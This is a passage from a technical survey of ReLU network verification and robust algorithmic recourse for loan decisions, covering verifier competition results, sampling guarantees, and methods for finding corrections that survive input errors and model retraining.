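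Restricting verification to small networks or small boxes does not make it easy in general. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard (as hard as proving that a formula has no solution) even for a single hidden layer and a single output, over any region with an interior. Verification also remains hard without finely tuned weights. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and shows, under a standard assumption, that no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

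Restricting the number of changeable features helps in theory. Enumerating linear pieces takes time that grows like n^(k·d), for k hidden layers of at most n units and d changeable features, which is polynomial in n when k and d are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that this is essentially the best possible in the worst case, again under a standard assumption. For the mortgage network, with five layers of 200 units and two changeable features, n^(k·d) is about 10²³. The estimate for random networks was about 500,000 pieces in a two-feature plane, so the worst-case figure is a poor guide to what a lender would encounter.

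These results all concern the hardest networks that someone could construct, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Incomplete methods can still be fast. Interval bounds, for example, take one pass through any network. But the results make it very unlikely that anyone will build a verifier that is sound, complete and always fast, so users should expect some queries to end in "unknown".

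### What current verifiers can do

The annual contest, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of what works. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven the year before. The 2026 contest had 3,618 queries, 3,373 of them in the regular track. The queries covered 553 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters.

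| Tool | Place | Score (at most 2,400) | Regular-track queries solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the bound propagation and branch and bound described above. It has won every year since 2021, and it also solved all 245 queries in the extended track. Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

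SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that uses gradients to search for violating inputs, then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 violating inputs, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Refuting a false claim is often easy, and more elaborate methods help mainly in proving true ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple methods because the designers of several benchmarks had removed queries that plain bound propagation could prove.

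The results vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 76.2% |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 99.3% |
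| Small images (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Photographs (VGG16) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | no result |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | no result |

Loan decision networks most resemble those in the first two rows, which have few inputs and fully connected layers. Time limits for those rows were short, at 20 seconds per query for the sentence networks and just under two minutes for the aircraft networks. PyRAT took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45 aircraft queries. The mortgage network of Zhang and colleagues has about 165,000 parameters, more than the aircraft networks and fewer than the small-image networks. These tools should be able to check a box of corrections for it when only a few features can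 vary, although the contest included no credit model.

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. The published count includes both false certificates and violating inputs that were missing or failed the organisers' check, which has its own rules on numerical tolerance. One tool, Agate, produced 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results, and its developer reports that a late bug corrupted its violating inputs.

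The contest can expose a false certificate only if another tool finds a violating input. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool reported 123. Nobody refuted any of the 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with findable violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound results. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this by hiding violating inputs where standard searches miss them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these inputs and gave one incorrect answer, while SuperSimple's gradient search found none. A lender with a lot at stake could reasonably run two independent verifiers and issue the certificate only if both return "unsat".

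### The distance from large language models

Verifiers do not yet scale to a full large language model, so none can certify such a model's behaviour over a region of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) therefore verified GPT-2 and four other open models one layer at a time. For each layer, they built a set of internal states from reworded sentences, then bounded how far an interpretable stand-in for part of the layer could differ from the original. They did not carry a set of input texts through the earlier layers, so their guarantees do not cover the whole computation from input text to answer.

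*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar limit. It certifies individual attention queries, which govern how one position in a text draws on the others, in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers. The model has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

VGG16 has more parameters than this, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about it, though some of those queries changed a single pixel. Parameter count alone therefore does not explain the gap. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a weighted sum followed by ReLU. The contest's vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries unsolved.

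### When the answer is "unknown"

An "unknown" result does not show whether the correction is stable, so a lender should not tell the applicant that the advice is unstable. De Palma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their explanation method, which puts features whose queries timed out in a separate group. Earlier methods counted those features as important to the decision.

The simplest is to shrink the box. Around (0.7, 0.7), each method's bound falls steadily as the radius r grows:

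| Method | Lower bound on the score | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | 0.3 − 6r | 0.05 |
| linear relaxation | 0.3 − 5r | 0.06 |
| exact | 0.3 − 4r | 0.075 |

If the network accepts a whole box, it also accepts every smaller box inside it, so binary search can approximate the largest radius that the verifier can certify. Ten queries narrow the range of possible radii about a thousandfold. The box can have a different width for each feature. For example, an applicant who controls one feature exactly can give it an interval of zero width and keep the tolerance for the others.

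Splitting the box into parts and checking each one keeps the box at its full size. Branch and bound already splits internally, but splitting by hand helps an incomplete verifier, as it helped the interval method at x1 = 0.7. If only some parts pass, the lender can offer just those.

More time sometimes helps, but with sharply diminishing returns, because each further split can double the number of subproblems. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 queries about six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. About 5% of the queries still timed out, and for one network 14% did. The contest included 60 of these queries, weighted toward the slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them, Vibecheck 55% and PyRAT 27%, so trying a different tool can matter as much as waiting longer.

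### Falling back on sampling

When no verifier finishes, random testing can still support a weaker claim. The rule that Marzari and colleagues used to test their boxes works for any box. If the network rejects 0.1% or more of the volume, the probability that it accepts n points drawn independently and uniformly is at most 0.999^n. Requiring that to be no more than 0.01 gives

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603.

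If about 4,600 random points from the box all pass, there is 99% confidence that the network rejects less than 0.1% of the box. The number of points needed does not depend on the number of features or the size of the network, and running a small network 4,600 times takes little computation. Raising the confidence to 99.9% requires about 6,900 points, and lowering the bound to 0.01% at 99% confidence requires about 46,000.

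The 99% means that a box with 0.1% or more of its volume rejected has at most a 1% chance of passing the test. Someone who tries 100 such boxes can therefore expect up to one to pass, so the user should fix the box before drawing the points and report every attempt.

Even a properly run random test can miss a small rejected region. The box of radius 0.076 around (0.7, 0.7) is just over the true limit of 0.075, and the network rejects a region at its lower corner that covers about 0.013% of the box. The probability that 4,603 random points all miss this region is 55%. The statement "less than 0.1% is rejected" would be correct, but an applicant who made the smallest changes the advice allows would be refused.

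When many features vary, a pocket can be much larger than this in every feature and still be missed. In a box with 20 features, a pocket that covers half the range of each feature takes up less than a millionth of the volume, so the chance that any of the 4,603 points falls inside it is about 0.4%.

SobolBox, another entry in the 2026 contest, illustrates the risk. It tests the network at evenly spread points, searches further around the extremes, and returns "unsat" if none of the points it tested violates the claim. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 21 queries about image generators, the two leading verifiers each found violating inputs for 12, while SobolBox found them for 10 and gave two incorrect answers.

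## Finding the nearest correction whose whole box is certified

A verifier can check a chosen box but does not help choose one. Shrinking a failed box until it passes may leave the applicant with less room for error than they need. Maragno and colleagues instead fix the radius first, then look for the smallest change that puts the applicant at the centre of a verified box of that size.

Write x for the applicant's present input, x′ for the corrected one and s for the error in carrying out the advice. The problem is to minimise

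‖x′ − x‖₁

subject to g(x′ + s) ≥ 0 for every s with ‖s‖∞ ≤ e.

Further constraints can limit each feature. Maragno and colleagues hold categorical features fixed, because allowing for error in a feature such as property type would split the box into separate slices.

### Why duality does not help

The constraint must hold for infinitely many errors, but solvers accept only finitely many constraints. For a linear score, the dual-norm condition from the section on margins covers every error s with a single constraint.

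A similar method works whenever the search for the worst error is a linear program. Every such program has a dual, a second linear program whose maximum equals the minimum of the first. Any solution of the dual with a value of at least 0 therefore proves that no error brings the score below 0. So instead of checking every error, a solver can look for such a dual solution and x′ at the same time.

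With a ReLU network, finding the worst error is a mixed-integer program, because each undecided unit needs an on/off variable. Its linear relaxation still has a dual, but the dual's highest value can lie below the true minimum. In the box of radius 0.07 around (0.7, 0.7), the lowest score is 0.02, while the relaxation from the previous section gives a lower bound of −0.05. A search that used the relaxation would still be sound, but it would reject this correction and others like it, possibly including the nearest one.

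### Alternating between two problems

Maragno and colleagues instead add constraints one at a time, using a method from robust optimisation:

1. Start a list of displacements that contains only s = 0.
2. Solve the master problem: find the nearest x′ that the network accepts after every displacement on the list.
3. Solve the adversarial problem: find the displacement within the box that gives the lowest score.
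4. If that score is high enough, stop. Otherwise add the displacement to the list and go back to step 2.

For the applicant at (0.2, 0.4) and a radius of 0.05, the search takes two rounds:

| Displacements on the list | Proposed correction | L1 distance | Worst input in its box | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.2, 1.05) | 0.65 | (0.15, 1) | −0.2 |
| (0, 0) and (−0.05, −0.05) | (0.2, 1.15) | 0.75 | (0.15, 1.1) | 0 |

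The first proposal is the ordinary nearest correction, which lies on the decision boundary. The second moves the whole box up to the boundary, so the radius adds 0.10 to the distance. In both rounds, other points are equally near, and the solver's choice among them is arbitrary. The second round could also return (0.675, 0.675), for example.

The worst corner scores exactly 0. Maragno and colleagues count that score as accepted, but it does not count as accepted in the example network. With the threshold raised to 0.002, as suggested in the section on margins, the search returns (0.2, 1.151).

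Each master problem leaves out some of the real constraints, so its proposal can be nearer than the true answer but never further away. A proposal that passes the adversarial problem satisfies all the constraints, so it is the nearest correction that does.

### Crossing gaps and proving that nothing exists

The master problem covers all the linear pieces at once, so, unlike Polaris, it can find a correction on the other side of a rejected region. For example, the one-feature network with the score |x − 1| − 0.2 rejects everything between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an applicant is at 0.9, cannot go below 0.75 and needs a radius of 0.1.

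| Proposed correction | Distance | Worst displacement | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

After the first round, a correction below the gap would have to be at 0.7 or less, which the applicant cannot reach, so the next proposal is above the gap.

Unlike Polaris, the search can also prove that no suitable correction exists. For example, the network with the score 0.2 − |x − 1| accepts only the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. For an applicant at 0.5 who needs a radius of 0.25, the search proposes 0.8 and then 1.05. The third master problem then has no solution, because a box 0.5 wide does not fit into an interval 0.4 wide.

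Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that there can be no correction that tolerates the required error for anyone a model classifies, even if each person has a correction that works when followed exactly.

### Why the search ends

Maragno and colleagues take their convergence theorem from *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009). If the allowed inputs are bounded and the score is Lipschitz continuous, then for any tolerance ε > 0, the search stops after finitely many rounds, and every input in the final box scores at least τ − ε, where τ is the threshold.

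The proof rests on how far apart the proposals must be. If the search rejects a proposal x′, some displacement s brings its score below τ − ε. Every later proposal y must score at least τ after the same displacement. The two scores differ by more than ε, so

ε < |g(y + s) − g(x′ + s)| ≤ L·‖y − x′‖.

Any two proposals are therefore more than ε/L apart, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. Mutapcic and Boyd work with convex problems, but this argument doesn't use convexity, so it also applies to a network whose set of accepted inputs may not be convex.

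Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, use the same argument to bound the number of rounds for a different kind of classifier. The bound grows exponentially with the number of features. For k features that each span a range of width D, with distances in the L-infinity norm, there can be at most (D·L/ε + 1)^k proposals. In the example network, with features from 0 to 2, L = 4 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 64 million rounds, but the search needed only two. The theorem guarantees that the search ends, but it is almost no help in predicting the running time.

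Maragno and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without Lipschitz continuity. A classifier outputs 1 when x2 is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The required radius is 1, so the nearest stable correction has x2 = −0.5. All rejected inputs have the same output, so a displacement that barely crosses the boundary has the same value in the adversarial problem as one that goes far past it. If the solver keeps returning displacements that barely cross, the proposals move to −0.25, then −0.3125, and approach −1/3, where the box still contains rejected inputs.

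A ReLU network's score avoids this problem because it is continuous and has a bounded slope, so in the adversarial problem it distinguishes deep violations from shallow ones. Using only the network's yes-or-no decision would lose the guarantee. Decision trees have the same flaw, which Maragno and colleagues fix by replacing the tree's output with a continuous function that decreases as a point moves deeper into a rejecting leaf.

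Only the adversarial problem has to be solved exactly for the final box to be verified. If the solver misses the worst displacement, the search can stop too early and return a box that contains rejected inputs. If the master problem's solution works but isn't optimal, the box is still verified, but the applicant has to change more than necessary.

### What is left when time runs out

A search that times out still yields the proposals from every completed round. Maragno and colleagues report each proposal's distance from the original input and the largest radius at which its box is accepted, so a decision-maker can choose a smaller region than planned. The last completed master problem also gives a lower bound on the distance to any correction with the full radius.

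The latest proposal is not always the best. In the four runs that Maragno and colleagues plot, the distance only increased, while the radius went up and down. Each new constraint rules out one bad displacement, but the nearest point that satisfies it may be closer to the boundary in another direction. The first proposal lies on the boundary, so its radius is 0 and it is never useful as a region.

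### Results on three datasets

The experiments used three public datasets, on forged banknotes, diabetes and radar signals from the ionosphere, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. For each network, Maragno and colleagues picked 20 inputs at random and allowed 1,000 seconds per input on a laptop processor. The table gives average times in seconds for box-shaped regions.

| Hidden layers | Radius | Banknotes (4 features) | Diabetes (8 features) | Ionosphere (34 features) | Ionosphere runs timed out |
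|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 of 20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 13 | 0 of 20 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 0 of 20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 61 | 10 of 20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 of 20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 230 | 10 of 20 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 19 | 1 of 20 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 290 | 10 of 20 |

No run on the two smaller datasets timed out. The Ionosphere averages must exclude timed-out runs, because ten of those at 1,000 seconds each would alone bring the mean to at least 500 seconds. The typical wait for the 100-unit network is therefore much longer than the average in the table.

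On the banknote and diabetes data, the search needed only between 1 and 1.8 iterations on average. The first proposal always lies on the boundary, so an average of 1 presumably means that one added displacement was enough, as in the worked example.

Among the runs that timed out, those with three layers of ten units and a target radius of 0.05 had best proposals with an average radius of 0.039, which an applicant could still use. With 100 units, the average was 0.000 at both target radii. In those runs the solver evidently got no further than the first one or two master problems, so the obstacle may have been finding an ordinary nearest correction, before the stability requirement made much difference.

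Maragno and colleagues conclude that running time depends mainly on the complexity of the model and less on the number of features. This fits their results for decision-tree ensembles but not for neural networks. For the 100-unit network, the search took about four seconds with four or eight features and failed half the time with 34. A mortgage applicant who can change only two features may therefore be an easier case than the size of the mortgage network suggests, but the experiments did not test cases with fixed features.

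Regions defined by the L2 norm were harder still. On the Ionosphere data, with a radius of 0.01 and a network of three layers of ten units, the search timed out on 18 of 20 inputs for L2 regions and on none for boxes.

The master problem accounts for most of the growth in time, because it needs a separate copy of the network for every displacement on the list. With 100 units and three displacements, it has 300 on/off variables, while the adversarial problem always has 100. When Maragno and colleagues timed both steps for an ensemble of 100 trees on the diabetes data, the adversarial problem stayed fast, while the time for the master problem grew exponentially from round to round.

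Some of the computation may be avoidable, because the experiments used a constant of 100 in the on/off constraints of every network, a bound that is usually much looser than necessary.

### Comparison with a gradient method

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had earlier used gradients on the same problem. Their method also alternates between a correction and its worst case, but it searches for the worst case by following the slope of the loss within the allowed ball. It then adjusts the correction, increases the penalty for rejection, and stops once the network accepts the worst point found. For a neural network, the slope can lead to a point that is only locally the worst, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the result.

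They place the uncertainty in the applicant's starting features. In the causal version of the method, an error in one feature affects others, so a drop in income, for instance, also reduces savings. When features do not influence each other, moving the starting features is equivalent to moving the corrected input, which is what Maragno and colleagues do.

Maragno and colleagues ran both methods on ten inputs per network, with L2 balls and larger radii than in their main experiments. The table gives the share of corrections that were at least the required distance from the decision boundary.

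| Dataset and hidden units | Radius | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Maragno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, 50 | 0.1 | 80% | 100% |
| Banknotes, 50 | 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes, 50 | 0.1 | 60% | 100% |
| Diabetes, 50 | 0.2 | 0% | 80% |
| Ionosphere, 10 | 0.1 | 70% | 100% |
| Ionosphere, 10 | 0.2 | 40% | 100% |
| Ionosphere, 50 | 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Ionosphere, 50 | 0.2 | 30% | 100% |

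On the smaller Ionosphere network, one in ten of the gradient method's corrections did not change the decision even at the suggested point. The exact method missed its target only on the diabetes data, where it ran out of time on two of the ten inputs. It still returned working corrections for those two, with a smaller radius.

The comparison uses only ten inputs per row, and its radii favour the exact method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who designed the gradient method, measure errors in standard deviations. In their tests on neural networks, the method worked well at 0.001 and 0.01 but left some corrections fragile at 0.1 and 0.5. A feature that runs from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a radius of 0.2 on that scale is at least 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison therefore tests the gradient method in a range where its designers had already found it unreliable.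 It also counts a near miss as a failure and reports no running times.

### Faster searches since 2025

Recent work speeds up parts of this search. The largest gain is in finding a single nearby correction, which is what the first master problem does. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give a method that goes through at most ten rounds of the following steps:

- It changes one feature at a time, by amounts based on how steeply the score can change in that feature.
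- It follows the slope to where the local affine formula predicts the boundary.
- It applies the same formula from the original input, in case the boundary is closer in that direction.
- It runs the network on the candidates in batches and keeps up to 16 promising ones for the next round.

Pal and colleagues tested DASH on two credit datasets, an income dataset and a criminal-justice dataset, using networks with 2 to 32 layers of 64 units. The median search took 0.061 seconds. On the networks with up to eight layers, they also ran exact solvers with a 60-second limit. The solvers proved the smallest possible distance in 3,448 of 5,400 cases (64%). DASH found a working correction in all of those cases, and in 82.7% of them the correction's distance was within 1% of the smallest possible.

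DASH could be used to solve the master problem, which asks for a point where the lowest of several scores is at least 0. Pal and colleagues show that their slope bounds carry over to combined scores of this kind. DASH does not certify boxes itself, but the final box would still be verified if the adversarial problem were solved exactly. However, the search could no longer prove that the correction is the nearest, or that none exists. Pal and colleagues tested DASH only on single points, so how much computation it would save here is unknown.

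Other methods target the adversarial problem. *L2O-CCG* (2026) trains a model to find bad scenarios quickly in general robust optimisation, but still uses exact solvers for the master problem and the final check. For Maragno and colleagues' ensemble of trees, this would have sped up the adversarial step, which was already fast.

The adversarial problem also becomes hard on a large network, where a modern verifier is a better choice than a plain mixed-integer program. Successive rounds query the same network about similar boxes, so later rounds may be able to reuse some of the earlier work. De Palma and colleagues do this for their own explanations by starting each query from the branches of earlier ones, and they report results on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs and similar units.

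A lender with many applicants could do much of the computation in advance. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) certifies a collection of boxes in which every input gets the desired decision, and records the areas it has not resolved. For a new applicant, the nearest point in a certified box is a working correction, and no correction outside the certified boxes can be closer than the nearest unresolved area. If the certified box is at least as close as that area, the correction is provably the nearest. Shrinking each box by e on every side would leave only e-stable corrections, but would miss any correction whose own box spans two certified boxes.

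Vidal and Ferry cite estimates that general-purpose mixed-integer solvers also became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to the mid-2020s, through better algorithms and hardware combined. The same search would therefore probably take less time now than Maragno and colleagues reported in 2023, although the master problem still grows with every round.

The lender can also make the search easier when it trains the network. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes training penalties that make later verification much faster, but notes that retraining is not always possible. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a penalty that keeps the network close to linear around the training data and makes it rely less on features people cannot change. This penalty raised the share of people for whom their method found a stable correction,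 sometimes substantially. Accuracy fell on only two of their five datasets, by at most 3%.

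## Keeping the guarantee when the model is retrained

A certificate covers only the weights it was computed for. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) points out that applicants often need months to act on advice, or years if it involves earning a degree. If the lender retrains the network in the meantime, the new version can reject an applicant who followed the advice exactly.

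Choosing a larger input radius does not solve this in general. Maragno and colleagues show why with a linear classifier that ignores its first feature:

g = 0·x1 + x2 − 1

Pick any input radius r and any weight change d, however large r is and however small d is. For an applicant at (2r/d, 0), the point (2r/d, 1 + r) is a correction that tolerates any error smaller than r. Now suppose retraining moves the weight on x1 from 0 to −d. The score at the correction becomes −2r + r = −r, so the new model rejects it. (The paper places the applicant at x1 = r/(2d), where the new score would still be positive. The example needs the larger value used here.)

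The example depends on x1 being large (it is 10 when r = 0.05 and d = 0.01). If x1 could not exceed 1, this weight change would lower the score by at most d, and any radius above d would outweigh it. When the features are bounded, a correction that is stable to input errors therefore has some protection against retraining, but the amount depends on the network and has to be calculated.

### Letting every weight vary

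Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, consider every network with the same architecture whose weights and constants each differ from the original by at most d. They replace each parameter θ with the interval from θ − d to θ + d, call the result an interval abstraction, and compute the range of scores it can give the correction. If the lowest score is at least 0, every network in the set accepts the correction. (The example network accepts only scores above 0.)

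Take the correction at (0.7, 0.7) in the example network, where the score is 0.3. The sum inside h1 is lowest when both weights fall to 1 − d and the constant falls to −1 − d, which gives 0.4 − 2.4d. The sum inside h2 is highest when its weights rise to 1 + d and −1 + d and its constant rises to d, which gives 2.4d. Lowering the output weights and the final constant by d as well gives the lowest score:

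(2 − d)(0.4 − 2.4d) − (1 + d)(2.4d) − 0.5 − d = 0.3 − 8.6d

| | d = 0 | d = 0.02 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest h1 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.28 |
| highest h2 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.12 |
| lowest score | 0.3 | 0.128 | −0.13 |

The correction is certified for d = 0.02 and refuted for d = 0.05. The limit is just under 0.035.

The score of −0.13 is a real violation because the input is fixed and every unit has its own parameters, so one network can have all the worst values at once. This no longer holds in deeper networks, because simple interval bounds can again combine values that cannot occur together.

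Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem with a mixed-integer program. It uses on/off variables like those for checking a box, but each unit's sum may now lie anywhere in a range. If the previous layer's outputs are z₁, z₂ and so on, the range runs from

(w₁ − d)·z₁ + (w₂ − d)·z₂ + … + b − d

to the same expression with every minus d changed to plus d. Each z is a single variable, so the solver has to use the same value for every unit that receives it.

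These expressions give the correct ends of the range only if no z is negative. ReLU guarantees this for the hidden layers, and Jiang and colleagues scale their features to run from 0 to 1. Many lenders standardise features instead, which makes some values negative. The two ends must be swapped for those values, so an implementation that copies the published constraints unchanged could produce false certificates.

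### What robust corrections cost

The test checks a proposed correction. To find one that passes, Jiang and colleagues run an ordinary search, test the result, and search farther from the original input each time the result fails. Their version that changes the input least, MCE-R, uses a mixed-integer solver for the ordinary search.

They tested it on networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units, using datasets on income, reoffending and two kinds of credit. They trained each network on half the data, then checked every correction on 15 retrained networks. Some were trained on all the data, some on the original half minus 1%, and some were fine-tuned from the original network on a tenth of the other half. The table compares the nearest ordinary corrections with those from MCE-R at two values of d. Distances are L1, with features scaled to between 0 and 1.

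| Dataset | Ordinary corrections that survived | Distance, ordinary | Distance, smaller d | Distance, larger d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48.5% | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 25.6% | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 63.3% | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 22.0% | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.049 |

At least 99.8% of the MCE-R corrections survived at both values of d. On the credit datasets, the smaller d was 0.02, and the larger was 0.091 on one and 0.04 on the other. Robustness multiplied the distance by 1.4 to 2.3 at the smaller d and by 2 to 5.7 at the larger one. The larger d barely improved survival in these tests, because almost all the corrections already survived at the smaller one.

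### PROPLACE

The nearest robust correction can be a combination of features that hardly anyone has. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) presents PROPLACE, a method that tries to avoid this. PROPLACE finds the k nearest training inputs that pass the interval test and searches only weighted averages of these inputs and the applicant's own.

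Within that region, PROPLACE alternates between two problems, as the search for the nearest stable box does, but its list contains changed networks instead of displacements.

Leaving aside the restriction to plausible inputs, the applicant at (0.2, 0.4) needs two rounds for d = 0.02:

| Networks on the list | Proposed correction | L1 distance | Lowest score of any network in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
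| the original | (0.2, 1.05) | 0.650 | −0.114 |
| the original and the worst one found | (0.2, 1.109) | 0.709 | about 0 |

The published program for finding the worst network multiplies unknown weights by unknown unit outputs, so it is not linear beyond the first layer. Using the range constraints from the interval test instead keeps the program linear and gives the same minimum. The worst network's weights can then be computed from the solution.

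The search has an answer if at least one training input passes the interval test, because that input is itself a robust correction. The convergence proof follows Mutapcic and Boyd's argument, with a slightly higher threshold to allow for the stopping tolerance. The search returns the nearest robust correction in the restricted region, but a nearer one may exist outside it.

For each of the same four datasets, Jiang and colleagues generated corrections for 50 rejected inputs and tested them on 20 retrained networks. All corrections from PROPLACE and from an earlier version of the iterative mixed-integer method remained valid, so the two methods differ only in distance and plausibility. The local outlier factor measures plausibility; a value near 1 means the correction resembles its neighbours in the data, and a value above 1.5 suggests an outlier.

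| Dataset | Distance, iterative | Distance, PROPLACE | Outlier factor, iterative | Outlier factor, PROPLACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.024 | 0.046 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| COMPAS | 0.040 | 0.039 | 1.71 | 1.24 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.059 | 0.058 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| HELOC | 0.044 | 0.057 | 2.48 | 1.04 |

RobX, another method in the comparison, looks for corrections where the original network's output stays high and steady under small random changes to the input, but it has no worst-case certificate. Its corrections on HELOC all survived retraining, though only 30% of them passed the interval test. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a correction will fail in practice.

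### Sampling changed networks

Checking a single correction takes one run of a fixed network, but the check becomes hard once the weights can vary. In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding whether any two networks in the resulting set disagree about a given input is NP-complete. They encode 3-SAT as a network, as in the hardness proof for verifying boxes, but represent the truth values as choices of weights instead of inputs.

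They therefore use sampling, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of certainty. Their tool, APΔS, draws networks at random from the set and runs the correction through each one. The number of networks needed comes from the same formula as for random inputs in a box. If 1,378 networks all accept, there is 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the set would. (The paper gives the share that might reject as 0.05, which should be 0.005.) To find the largest d that a correction tolerates, the tool doubles d until some sampled network rejects, then narrows the range by bisection. It only runs networks, so it works for any architecture and needs no solver.

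In the example, sampling and worst-case analysis can disagree. At (0.7, 0.7) with d = 0.05, the interval test found a network with a score of −0.13. Rejection requires most of the nine parameters to move in the wrong direction at once, and a rough calculation puts the share of such networks at about one in 4,000. A sample of 1,378 would miss all of them about 70% of the time. The resulting statement about 99.5% of the set would be true, but its value to the applicant depends on whether retraining resembles a random draw. The theorem doesn't show that it does, and training changes all the weights together in response to the data.

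As with random tests of boxes, trying corrections until one passes favours those that passed by luck. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, checked the output of APΔS with a fresh sample of networks. On a wine-quality dataset, the search returned a correction for 99.8% of requests, but only 78.0% of requests ended with a correction that passed the fresh test. A single rejection fails that test, so the failures do not prove that more than 0.5% of the networks reject those corrections, but they do mean that the certificate should come from a new sample.

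### The case against worst-case intervals

Marzari and colleagues argue that worst-case guarantees make corrections larger than necessary, because a correction must be rejected if it fails on even one network in the set, however unlikely that network is. To test this, they kept Jiang and colleagues' iterative search but replaced the interval test with sampling. They generated 50 corrections per dataset with each version, then retrained the network on twice as much data.

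| Dataset | Assumed d | Largest actual change | Distance, worst case | Distance, sampling | Survived, worst case | Survived, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.212 | 0.077 | 100% | 100% |
| NO2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 100% | 100% |
| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 100% | 94% |

Sampling cut the distance by between 10% and 64%, and three of the 50 credit corrections failed. The test was small, with one retrained network per dataset.

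In all four cases, retraining moved some parameter by more than twice the assumed limit, and on the credit data by more than 25 times the limit (see the columns for d). Neither guarantee applied to the retrained networks, so the survival rates show only that these corrections lay well inside the accepted region.

Kostrzewa and Zięba ran a broader test with eight kinds of model change, 25 changed networks of each kind, and five original networks per dataset. On a breast-cancer dataset, 94% of the APΔS corrections remained valid after small random changes to the parameters, the kind of change the method is designed for. Only 11% remained valid after retraining from a new random starting point, and 16% after a change of architecture.

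The next table shows averages over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread. RNCE, also by Jiang and colleagues, returns the nearest training input that passes the interval test. Here the test uses d = 0.005.

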